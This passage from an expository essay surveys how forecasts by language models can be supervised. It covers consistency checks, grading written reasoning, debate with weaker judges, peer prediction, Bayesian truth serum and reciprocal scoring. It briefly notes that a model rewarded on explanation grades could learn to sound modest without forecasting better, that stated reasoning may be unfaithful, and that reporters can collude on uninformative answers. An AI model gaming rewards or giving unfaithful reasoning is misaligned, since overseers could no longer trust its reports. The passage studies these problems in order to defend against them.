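The check from the ceasefire example did best on the platform questions and nearly best on the news questions, so its success probably isn't luck. The combined result is less impressive because better models tend to be better at most things. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with the same Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

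A consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50 percent to everything passes several of the checks, including the one on opposites. It fails the ceasefire check, because half of 50 percent is 25 percent, not 50. But a forecaster who imagines one future in detail, and gives 100 percent to everything in it and zero to everything else, will pass all ten checks even if none of it happens.

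This makes consistency a poor target by itself. Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts as the imaginary trader would made them more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably make them more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how making forecasts consistent can make one of them worse. A model gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least one point and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least five, which is impossible. The smallest repair that makes the forecasts consistent changes both to 45 percent. If the true probabilities are 40 and 30 percent, the first forecast was right and is now wrong, so an analyst who needs only that forecast is worse off. The total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025. For constraints like this one, the smallest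 repair can never increase the total squared error, because the true probabilities are consistent too.

Yuan and colleagues thought the reasoning behind each forecast might show which one to change. They trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read a group of related forecasts with their reasoning and revise them. The training penalised three things about equally: the Brier score on past questions, inconsistency, and distance from the original forecasts. They then tested it on a GPT-5.1 system's forecasts for 1,587 ForecastBench questions. The original Brier score was 0.152, and these are the changes:

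| Method | Brier score | Violations of "must add up to 100%" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Combining ten separate runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest repair | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last method made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. When the researchers removed the written reasoning from the trained model's input, its improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 percent. The results don't show that training on consistency alone would help, because the model also learned from outcomes. Training on outcomes can itself improve consistency, as it did in Chandak and colleagues' model.

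Supervisors should also vary how they present the questions. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the inconsistency of models' forecasts of events based on stock returns by calculating the largest guaranteed profit from betting against them. Adding irrelevant details to the questions could increase the inconsistency by an order of magnitude, so a model that passes on short, clear questions may fail on the longer, less orderly ones people ask in practice.

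### Grading the reasoning

Consistency checks ignore the forecaster's explanation, which most people would read first. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the IARPA tournament to test how much explanations reveal about accuracy. In the tournament's final season, forecasters rated the usefulness of other people's explanations from 1 to 5 without seeing the accompanying probabilities.

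The average ratings of 5,190 explanations were a poor guide to the forecasts' accuracy relative to the crowd, with a correlation of only 0.07. The ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with a measure of length, although longer explanations weren't associated with better forecasts. The raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign of a bad forecast.

The researchers then had GPT-4o score each explanation on 60 patterns, such as whether the writer used past statistics or oversimplified the situation. They used outcomes from the first three seasons to weight the patterns, then applied those weights to the fourth. The resulting grades correlated with accuracy at 0.23. This method resembles the delayed check described above, except that old outcomes train the grader as well as test it.

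The comparison with people wasn't entirely fair, because only GPT-4o saw the probabilities. One of its most informative patterns was whether the explanation matched the forecast, which the human raters couldn't check. GPT-4o might also have remembered outcomes from a tournament that ended in 2015. To rule that out, the researchers applied the same weights to 42,809 explanations for questions that resolved in summer 2025. The correlation was 0.16, slightly below the 0.19 for people's ratings of how helpful the explanations were.

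These correlations are low partly because a single outcome is noisy. Averaging over many explanations by the same forecaster reduces the noise. In a comparison across seasons, GPT-4o's grades had a correlation of 0.55 with forecasters' accuracy, while the forecasters' accuracy in the previous season had a correlation of 0.70. Explanations are therefore most useful when a forecaster has no track record. Even then, the grades were better at identifying weak forecasts than the best ones.

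People wrote all of these explanations, and none of them was trying to get a high grade from GPT-4o. If that grade were used as a training reward, a model could learn to mention base rates and sound modest without forecasting any better.

A model grader that agrees with people isn't necessarily trustworthy. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a model and human raters graded the reasoning behind 170 forecasts, and their average grades differed by less than half a point on a scale that went up to 4. A model that grades this much like people may also give higher grades to long explanations, as people do.

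Another problem is that the stated reasoning may not have produced the probability. Xu and colleagues note that a coherent explanation can be unfaithful, and that this is especially hard to detect in forecasting because nobody knows the outcome yet. For example, when Li and colleagues told models to ignore later events, the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned the memories that were probably affecting their forecasts. Yuan and colleagues showed that written reasoning contains information another model can use, but not that the original forecast came from that reasoning.

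A supervisor could test whether the uncertainty a model identifies as most important affects its forecast by requesting new forecasts under different assumptions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt for identifying the questions on which skilled forecasters would disagree and stating two contradictory answers to each. Suppose a model gives a ceasefire a 40 percent chance, lists whether Washington will offer security guarantees as the main uncertainty, and gives the guarantees a one-third chance. The supervisor can request a new forecast assuming each answer. Forecasts of 60 percent with guarantees and 30 percent without would be consistent with the original, since a third of 60 plus two thirds of 30 is 40. If both forecasts stay at 40 percent, the guarantees weren't driving the probability. Even if the forecasts differ, the test can't show whether the model is right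 about how much the guarantees matter.

### People forecasting with a model's help

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and Park gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. One group's assistant followed the habits of superforecasters, while another's was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both groups were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than a control group, whose weaker model gave no specific forecasts.

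Encouragingly, people did better with help, but the bad assistant helped about as much as the good one, which is worrying for supervision. One unusual question heavily affected the results, and without it the gains were 41 percent with the good assistant and 29 percent with the bad one. The trial also doesn't establish whether people forecast better than the assistants would have alone.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, made that comparison in a small pilot study. Volunteers in teams of three answered Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026, with or without a language model, and each person entered a separate forecast. Ming later sorted the people who had a model by how they had used it:

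| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Worked through the question with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with a model averaged 0.136, only a little better than people without one and much worse than the models alone. Those who used the model to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50 percent to every question. The nine who worked through the questions with the model did very well, but this is weak evidence that their method was the reason, because they also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, and Ming didn't assign the methods at random. Some people may also have been misclassified, since those who supposedly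 adopted the model's answer scored worse than the weakest of the four models, which scored 0.071.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) let human and artificial traders bet in the same markets on whether published findings would replicate. The paper reports that these mixed markets overall matched or beat markets with only one kind of trader, though results varied by field. The artificial traders alone predicted two of four marketing studies correctly, while the mixed market predicted one.

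Supervisors who all consult the same model might also start making the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for this on Metaculus by comparing human forecasts from before and after ChatGPT's release, and found no sign that people had picked up the models' biases. But Metaculus forecasters are unusually experienced, and the study did not randomly assign them to use a model.

### Debate and weaker judges

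Models can also review each other's forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), groups of three models answered 202 Metaculus questions, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. When three different models had the same information, their log loss (the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better) fell from 0.501 to 0.481. Groups made up of three copies of one model did not benefit.

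The improvement is small, and its p-value of 0.017 would not meet the usual threshold after a standard correction for testing four arrangements. But the failure with identical models makes sense. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions about how models update their beliefs, debate between models with identical inputs doesn't improve their expected accuracy. The paper proposes giving each model different evidence.

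These reviewers are about as capable as the forecasters, but scalable oversight needs methods that work for a weaker supervisor. One proposal is debate, in which two strong models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), weak judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, but only about as accurate as they were without help. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was largest when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer.

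Later evidence is mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports using debate to produce training rewards. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is less encouraging about model judges, though some of its judges were nearly as capable as the debaters.

Debate experiments like these are weak evidence for supervising forecasts, because they used questions with known answers, where one side is right and the other is wrong. When the question is a forecast, debaters arguing for 60 and 80 percent may both have a reasonable case. An experiment on forecasts could have one model argue for a higher probability and another for a lower one, then score the judge's final probability when the question resolves. A judge who always chose the midpoint between the two debaters' probabilities might score quite well, so a fair test would require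 the judge to do better than that.

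## How can answers be scored when no outcome will ever arrive?

If a government drops a planned banking rule and later asks its analysts whether the rule would have backfired, the question is unresolvable because nobody will ever observe the answer. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes several other reasons a usable outcome may be missing. A car's owner may be the only person who knows how often it breaks down. An admissions committee member with a veto can give a candidate a bad rating and then guarantee a matching outcome by rejecting the candidate. Some outcomes also arrive too late to motivate the people giving opinions now.

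In all these cases, other people may have looked at the same question. Peer prediction methods score a person's report against those people's reports instead of the missing outcome. This works because what one person has seen is evidence of what others have seen. For example, an analyst who finds the file on the banking rule alarming should raise their estimate of how many other analysts found it alarming too.

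### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest approach is to pay two people whenever their answers match. Miller and colleagues illustrate the problem with an eBay seller who has an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience with this seller will still expect the next buyer to have a good one. If the site pays for agreement, the unhappy buyer can expect to earn more by leaving a good review, and the site loses the information it most needs.

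This can happen even if bad experiences are fairly common. In an example from the same paper, half of all products are good and half are bad. Customers like a good product 85 percent of the time and a bad one 45 percent of the time. A customer who disliked a product should be 79 percent sure it is bad, but the next customer still has a 54 percent chance of liking it. If matching the next customer's review pays a dollar, the first customer earns an average of 54 cents for a false good review and 46 cents for an honest bad one.

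A language model rewarded this way would learn to give the answer others expect. It would have no incentive to report evidence they had missed.

### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues' solution is to treat each report as a forecast of what somebody else will say. Suppose two analysts read different evidence about the banking rule, and each reports that the risk was high or low. From similar cases, the organiser knows that if one analyst sees a high risk, the other has a 70 percent chance of seeing one too. If the first sees a low risk, that chance is 40 percent. The scoring then has three steps:

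1. The first analyst reports "high" or "low".
2. The organiser turns "high" into a 70 percent forecast that the second analyst will say "high", and "low" into a 40 percent forecast.
3. Once the second analyst has reported, the organiser gives the forecast a log score, which is better the closer it is to zero.

If the first analyst saw a high risk and the second reports honestly, the expected scores are:

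Honest report: 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61
False report: 0.7 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = −0.79

An analyst who saw a low risk expects a score of −0.67 for an honest report and −0.87 for a false one. The unhappy customer from the earlier example also expects a better score for honesty, −0.69 compared with about −0.75.

Honest reporting gives the first analyst the best expected score because the log score is strictly proper, and any other strictly proper rule would work too. The organiser will observe the second analyst's report, so the first analyst wants to be scored on the forecast of it they really believe, and only an honest report produces that forecast. The analyst doesn't have to do any of the calculations, but does have to trust the organiser to do them correctly. The method also requires that different observations lead to different forecasts. If seeing a high risk and seeing a low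 one both implied a 60 percent forecast, the analyst could lie without lowering their expected score.

The organiser also has to make reading the file worthwhile. An analyst who skips the file and says "high" expects a score of −0.72, while one who reads it and reports honestly averages −0.64. If reading takes $50 worth of time, the organiser has to pay more than about $610 per point to cover it. Multiplying every score by the same amount doesn't change which report is best, and adding a constant keeps the payments from being negative.

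The biggest practical difficulty is knowing the 70 and 40 percent figures. A shopping site can estimate them from past ratings, but an unusual policy question may have no past cases. If an analyst disagrees with the organiser's figures, a false report can have a higher expected score than an honest one. Suppose the first analyst saw a high risk but knows that the second is an optimist who has only a 50 percent chance of saying "high". The first analyst then expects a score of −0.78 for an honest report and −0.71 for a false one.

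Miller and colleagues suggest letting people report such background knowledge separately, preferably before they see the evidence. They concede that this doesn't always work. If an employee has one impression of a plan and another of what the boss will think of it, no scoring rule that compares the employee's report with the boss's can recover only the employee's own impression of the plan. The report will at least partly reflect what the employee expects the boss to think.

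### When everyone says the same thing

So far, the second analyst has been honest. Suppose instead that both analysts always say "high", whatever they read. Each then scores ln 0.7, or −0.36. An analyst who switched to "low" would score ln 0.4, or −0.92, so neither has a reason to change.

Economists call this an equilibrium, because neither analyst can score higher by changing only their own behaviour. Honest reporting is also an equilibrium, but its average score is −0.64, so the analysts score higher by ignoring the evidence, and they don't have to read it. Even if both always said "low", they would score −0.51.

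An equilibrium is uninformative if people's reports don't depend on the evidence. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that peer-prediction methods always have at least one such equilibrium. It also cites a proof that when two people answer one yes-or-no question and report nothing else, any method that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that gives higher scores. Changing the scoring rule therefore can't solve the problem in that case.

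Miller and colleagues guard against collusion by having participants fund each other's payments, which then add up to zero, so the group can't profit as a whole. This removes the extra money for always saying "high", but the analysts still save time by not reading the file. The researchers also suggest waiting until everyone has answered, then choosing at random which reports to compare. That makes a secret deal between two people harder, but it doesn't help against a habit that everybody shares.

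*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) mentions a modified version of peer prediction in which the honest equilibrium rewards participants strictly more than any other, but the organiser still needs to know everyone's starting beliefs. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes how to avoid needing that knowledge in advance, either by asking participants for their starting beliefs or by using many similar questions.

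### Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec of MIT took the first approach in 2004 with Bayesian truth serum. Respondents give their own answer and also predict what share of people will choose each answer. Their score has two terms:

Information score = ln(actual share who gave the respondent's answer / average predicted share)
Prediction score = the sum, over all answers, of actual share × ln(respondent's predicted share / actual share)

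The information score uses the geometric mean of the n predictions, which is the nth root of their product. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose 30 percent of respondents say that the banking rule would have backfired, and everyone had predicted 20 percent. The scores are:

| | Said it would have backfired | Said it wouldn't have |
|---|---|---|
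| Actual share | 30% | 70% |
| Predicted share | 20% | 80% |
| Information score | ln(0.3/0.2) = +0.41 | ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13 |
| Prediction score | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Total | +0.38 | −0.16 |

The minority earns more because its answer was more common than people predicted. The two terms are weighted equally here, so all the respondents' scores add up to zero.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) includes an example that helps explain why honest answers score well. The researchers asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes because they knew it was a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. In the researchers' model, 60 percent of people say yes if Philadelphia isn't the capital, and 90 percent would say yes if it were. Everybody knows both figures but not which one applies.

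Suppose people would consider the two possibilities equally likely if they had no evidence of their own. The information scores they can expect, assuming that everyone else is honest, are:

| Honest answer | Chance they give that it isn't the capital | Share they expect to say yes | Expected score for saying yes | Expected score for saying no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 78% | +0.02 | −0.33 |
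| No | 80% | 66% | −0.12 | +0.17 |

People who think the answer is no expect to be outnumbered two to one, so a payment for agreement would encourage them to say yes. Under the truth serum, they do better by saying no, because they believe the group will underestimate how many people say no. They expect 34 percent of people to say no, while those who think the answer is yes expect only 22 percent.

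The organiser doesn't need to know any of these figures, because the respondents' predictions take their place. But the theory requires respondents to have the same starting beliefs and to revise them correctly as they get evidence. It also requires enough respondents that one person's answer barely changes the averages, so the method isn't suited to a panel of three analysts. The assumption of shared starting beliefs is especially doubtful for political questions, where people often disagree about the background facts.

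Shnayder and colleagues also object that asking for predictions is cumbersome and that "people are notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities". This may be less of a problem for language models that have learned to forecast, but copies of one model aren't independent respondents.

### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

Bayesian truth serum determines what each respondent earns, but the organiser still has to decide which answer to believe. Prelec and colleagues propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In the Philadelphia example, 60 percent of people say yes and predict an average of 78 percent, while 40 percent say no and predict an average of 66 percent. The average prediction for yes is

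0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73%

Only 60 percent actually say yes, so the surprisingly popular answer is no, which is correct.

The rule works here because nobody knows whether to expect 60 or 90 percent. Each person's prediction falls between the two, so the average must be above the true figure of 60. More generally, an answer gets more votes if it is right than it would if it were wrong, so predictions that allow for both possibilities will underestimate the votes for the right answer. Prelec and colleagues prove this for questions with two possible answers, as long as not everyone votes for the right one. With three or more answers, people may underestimate the votes for several of them, and the organiser also has to look at what the supporters of each answer predicted.

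Giving more weight to people who say they are confident can't always identify the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. The researchers show this by constructing two questions on which two thirds of people say yes with 67 percent confidence, and one third say no with 83 percent confidence. The right answer is no to one question and yes to the other. Since the votes and confidence levels are identical, no formula that uses only those can get both questions right.

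Prelec and colleagues recommend their rule for questions that prediction markets can't settle, including conjectures about what a different policy would have done. They warn that the rule finds the best answer given the evidence people have, and that this answer may be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. They suggest making this limit explicit by asking what is more likely "given current evidence".

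The theory also assumes that people in the minority have real evidence. Suppose 10 percent of respondents believe a false story about a similar rule causing a bank run abroad, and therefore say that the government's rule would have backfired. Most of the others haven't heard the story, and respondents predict, on average, that 4 percent will give this answer. The answer is surprisingly popular, so the organiser would accept it. Under Bayesian truth serum, the people who believed the story would also earn a high information score.

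Someone who wants a particular answer to win could also cheat by predicting that hardly anyone will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest using Bayesian truth serum to discourage this, since a dishonest prediction lowers the respondent's own score.

### Subtracting agreement on unrelated questions

With many similar questions, the organiser can find out how often people would agree by chance. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, wanted to get careful judgments from people when the organiser can see neither the right answers nor how hard anyone is working. Shnayder and colleagues describe their method, which needs only two people and three questions. For example, two analysts could each assess three banking rules that the government dropped:

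1. Both analysts report whether each rule carried a high or low risk, without knowing how the organiser will use each answer.
2. The organiser picks one rule at random and pays each analyst a dollar if their answers on it match.
3. The organiser then compares the first analyst's answer on one of the remaining rules with the second analyst's answer on the other. If those match, each analyst loses a dollar.

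The answers in the last step are about different rules, so they match only as often as two unrelated answers would. Analysts who always say "high" gain a dollar and then lose it, so they earn nothing. With the earlier figures of 70 and 40 percent, honest analysts agree 66 percent of the time about the same rule and 51 percent of the time about different rules, so they earn about 15 cents on average.

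The subtraction also removes the unhappy customer's incentive to lie. After one customer dislikes a product, the next has a 54 percent chance of liking it, compared with 65 percent for a product chosen at random. A false good review therefore loses 11 cents on average (54 − 65), while an honest bad review earns 11 cents (46 − 35).

For yes-or-no questions, Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that if people's observations tend to agree, everyone earns more by reporting honestly than under any other combination of strategies. The one exception is that everyone could earn the same amount by swapping yes and no, but they would have to coordinate.

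Questions with more than two answers are harder. If two teachers grade essays from 1 to 5, one who thinks an essay deserves a 1 will expect the other to give it a 1 or a 2. They can earn more by agreeing to give a 1 to essays that deserve either grade, which loses information. Shnayder and colleagues studied the grades students gave each other on 104 assignment questions from online courses. The condition that rules out this kind of merging held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more. Probabilities would likely cause the same problem, because analysts who say 60 percent will often have colleagues who say 70.

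Their solution, Correlated Agreement, treats two answers as a match if seeing one makes the other more likely. A 1 and a 2 would then count as a match, so merging them gains nothing. As *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains, the organiser must know which pairs of answers tend to go together, but not the exact probabilities. With enough questions, the organiser can estimate this from the reports. The guarantee is slightly weaker than Dasgupta and Ghosh's. No strategy scores higher than honesty, and ignoring the evidence always scores lower, but some dishonest strategies that use the evidence may score the same.

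These guarantees assume that the questions look alike until somebody studies them. Suppose half of the dropped rules concern mortgages, and both analysts call those rules high-risk and all the others low-risk, without reading any further. They will always agree about the same rule and will agree about different rules half the time, so they will earn 50 cents on average, more than the 15 cents they would earn by doing honest work.

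Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and mention a proposal to check a random share of the answers against the truth. Some forecasting questions resolve, so they could provide those checks. But analysts must not be able to tell which questions the organiser will check, and they can easily tell a rule that the government dropped from one that is about to take effect.

### Honest answers can still be wrong

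Under their various assumptions, all of these methods make honesty a person's best strategy if everyone else is honest, but honest answers can still be wrong. Suppose all the analysts relied on the same faulty data, which made a harmless banking rule look dangerous. They would honestly report a high risk and could earn excellent scores for predicting each other's reports. The formulas don't take into account whether the rule is actually dangerous, so being wrong about it wouldn't lower anyone's score. Language models trained on much the same text may share errors in the same way, and rewarding them for predicting each other wouldn't correct those errors.

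An analyst who discovers the fault in the data may even score worse by reporting it. Suppose this analyst now thinks the risk was low, but is 90 percent sure that the next analyst will say "high". Under Miller and colleagues' method, with the same 70 and 40 percent figures, the analyst's expected score is −0.88 for honestly answering "low" and −0.44 for falsely answering "high". Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, the analyst would lose 33 cents on average by answering honestly and gain 33 cents by lying. Bayesian truth serum would reward the discovery only if more people had made it than the group predicted.

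## How well do rewards without outcomes work in practice?

Proofs about outcome-free rewards assume that people calculate well and expect each other to be honest. Whether the rewards still work when people don't is a question for experiments. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, ran two of them on one of the simplest methods, which they designed for questions about the distant future or about what a policy would change. It has four steps:

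1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. The members of each group research the question, share what they find, and each submit a forecast.
3. The organiser works out each group's median forecast.
4. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median.

Forecasters can't ask the other group what it will say, so they have to work out what skilled people would conclude after studying the question. For most forecasters, the best guide is their own honest conclusion.

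### Why forecasters might meet at the truth

In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. It is an equilibrium for all three to give any one of these answers, including zero.

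Now suppose Anna always does the research, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does. If they also believe that careful research leads everyone to the same answer, and the prize is worth the effort, their only sensible choice is to do the research too. One forecaster with a reputation for diligence can therefore rule out the lazy equilibria, but only on questions where careful people agree. When they disagree, Bob could do all the research and still not know what to answer.

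Karger and colleagues also model a forecaster who cares both about the truth and about the prize. The best forecast is then a weighted average:

forecast = (a × own estimate + b × expected forecast of the others) / (a + b)

where a is how much the forecaster cares about being right and b is the size of the prize. If the forecaster expects the others to be unbiased, the two estimates are the same, and the best forecast is the honest one. But suppose a forecaster believes that a risk is 20 percent, expects the others to say 30, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. The best forecast is then 27.5 percent. A bigger prize pays for more research, but it also pulls forecasts further towards any mistake that people expect the others to make.

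Private information causes the same problem. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language may ignore it because the other group probably hasn't seen it. The proposed solution is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. But whoever finds it still has to persuade the rest of the team, because one person's forecast barely changes the median.

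### A test against real outcomes

Karger and colleagues tested whether reciprocal scoring makes forecasts less accurate, using questions whose answers would become known. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten figures for 30 June, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID cases in India. They randomly assigned people to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. In one group the prizes went to the most accurate forecasters, in another to those who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and in the third to people drawn at random.

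The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the random-prize group's average. Lower is better.

| Group | Error of middle estimate | Error of all five estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, people who had to predict the panel did about as well as people who had to predict the outcome (p = 0.40), and both groups did better than the group with random prizes. The group predicting the outcome did better on the second measure (p = 0.03), but that result is hard to interpret because the measure isn't a proper score. Each person gave five estimates, ranging from a number the actual figure had a 5 percent chance of falling below to one it had a 5 percent chance of exceeding. The measure adds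 up the squared gaps between all five estimates and the actual figure, so a forecaster would do best on it by giving the same number five times.

The study was also too small to show that the two rewards are equally good. On the main measure, comparing averages instead of medians, prizes for accuracy improved forecasts by 0.18 and prizes for matching the panel improved them by 0.12. The difference is about the size of its standard error, so reciprocal scoring may have produced all of the benefit of accuracy prizes or only about half.

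I think the biggest limitation is that the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, which gave them a strong reason to predict the outcome. The experiment shows that people forecast well when they have to match a panel that is trying to be accurate, but not what happens when each group is rewarded only for matching the other, as it would be on an unresolvable question. Everyone also got a link to past data for each question, which made it easier to guess where the panel would start.

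There is some evidence that Bayesian truth serum works with people too. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, which Karger and colleagues cite, Frank and colleagues (2017) found that it made people more honest in online surveys.

### Forecasting what a policy would do

Karger and colleagues' second study used reciprocal scoring on questions that would never resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID that year and the next, and how 11 policies and two packages of policies would change those numbers.

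The wording of such questions matters. A forecast of how many people will die if the government mandates masks doesn't isolate the effect of the mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when deaths are high. A forecaster could believe that masks save lives and still correctly predict more deaths in a year with a mandate. The researchers therefore told the teams to assume that each policy began immediately and nothing else changed, then compared the answer with the forecast for no sudden change in policy.

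The forecasters thought a mask mandate would prevent about 30,000 deaths in 2020, and that combining it with a three-week stay-at-home order and free masks for everyone would prevent over 40,000. A $20 billion vaccine prize ranked last. The two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

Agreement between the teams is weak evidence that they were right. Both drew on published epidemiological models and news stories, so any errors in those would have affected both. The forecasts that could be checked were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but about 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The estimated effects of the policies could still be roughly right, but people who expected far fewer deaths than occurred may well have misjudged how many a policy could prevent.

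Later research supported some of the rankings. For example, it found that banning large gatherings did little compared with other measures, and the teams had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second to last. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams considered the most effective single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the version the teams ranked was stricter than most orders American states imposed.

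The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether reciprocal scoring produced better forecasts than a flat fee would have. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their beliefs by about 15 percent on average.

### Whose forecast should people predict?

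*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued for using the method on threats to human survival, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly or never. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it that summer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war answered 172 questions, some about the year 2100.

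The tournament didn't test reciprocal scoring on its own. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that participants could also earn money for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting smaller events that might lead to a catastrophe.

When people are rewarded for predicting a panel's forecast, the organiser's choice of panel largely determines the answer. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1 percent, even though the two groups had spent months in the same tournament. A participant trying to match the experts should therefore have answered about 6 percent, and one trying to match the superforecasters about 1 percent.

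Rewarding forecasters for matching the group with the better general record may not help. The superforecasters gave only a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Anyone who thought the chance was 20 percent, and was rewarded for matching the superforecasters, would have earned more by reporting a number closer to 2.3 percent.

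### Predicting a trusted evaluator

Another approach is to have forecasters predict what one trusted evaluator would conclude after studying the question properly. The evaluator studies only a random sample of the questions, after everyone has answered, and a proper scoring rule grades the predictions on that sample. Since forecasters don't know which questions the evaluator will study, they have a reason to take every question seriously.

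*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small experiment with this method. The evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in books and papers. Forecasters predicted her verdicts on claims about the Industrial Revolution, such as whether Britain's laws had been more favourable to industry than those of continental Europe.

Forecasters recruited through a mailing list and forecasting platforms predicted Van Nostrand's verdicts well. Their combined score was about what someone would get by giving the right answer a 70 percent probability. Workers hired from an online platform scored as if they had given it only 5 percent, and so did Van Nostrand when she guessed before doing the research.

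A dollar spent on the better forecasters reduced uncertainty on the important questions about 72 percent as much as a dollar spent on Van Nostrand. At that rate, hiring forecasters makes sense only if the evaluator can't work more hours. Van Nostrand also read some of the forecasters' comments before reaching her verdicts, so the forecasters may have influenced the answers they were predicting. The organisers describe the experiment as exploratory and say that no single result was very robust.

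They also suggest asking forecasters for their own opinion as well as their prediction of the evaluator's. Somebody who predicts the evaluator's opinion accurately and still disagrees with it probably knows something the evaluator doesn't. The analyst who has found a fault in everyone else's data could then report it without losing money.

### When random checks beat peer prediction

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) argues that occasional checks against the truth can work better than peer prediction. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's peer-prediction method, for example, analysts could earn more by calling every mortgage rule high-risk without reading it than by reading each rule and reporting their honest judgment.

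Suppose instead that an evaluator studies one rule in ten and pays each analyst $10 for matching the evaluator's verdict. If careful analysts match it 80 percent of the time, they earn an average of 80 cents per rule. If analysts who use the mortgage shortcut match it only half the time, they average 50 cents. Each analyst's pay doesn't depend on the other analysts' answers, so they gain nothing by all taking the same shortcut.

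This works if the evaluator can get closer to the truth than the analysts can, and the analysts can't tell which rules the evaluator will check. A teacher checking students' grades of each other's essays probably meets both conditions. If a government dropped a rule, the evaluator can study the question for longer but still can't observe the answer, so analysts would also earn money for predicting the evaluator's mistakes.

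Random checks are also less useful for training a model than for motivating paid workers. An employer can make up for checking only one answer in ten by paying ten times as much for it, because people work harder on all ten. A model learns only from answers that receive a reward, so checking 100 answers out of 1,000 gives it 100 training examples.

### Language models that predict each other

Peer prediction can reward every answer, which makes it attractive for training. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, which the researchers call the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The score for the answer it read is

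ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer)

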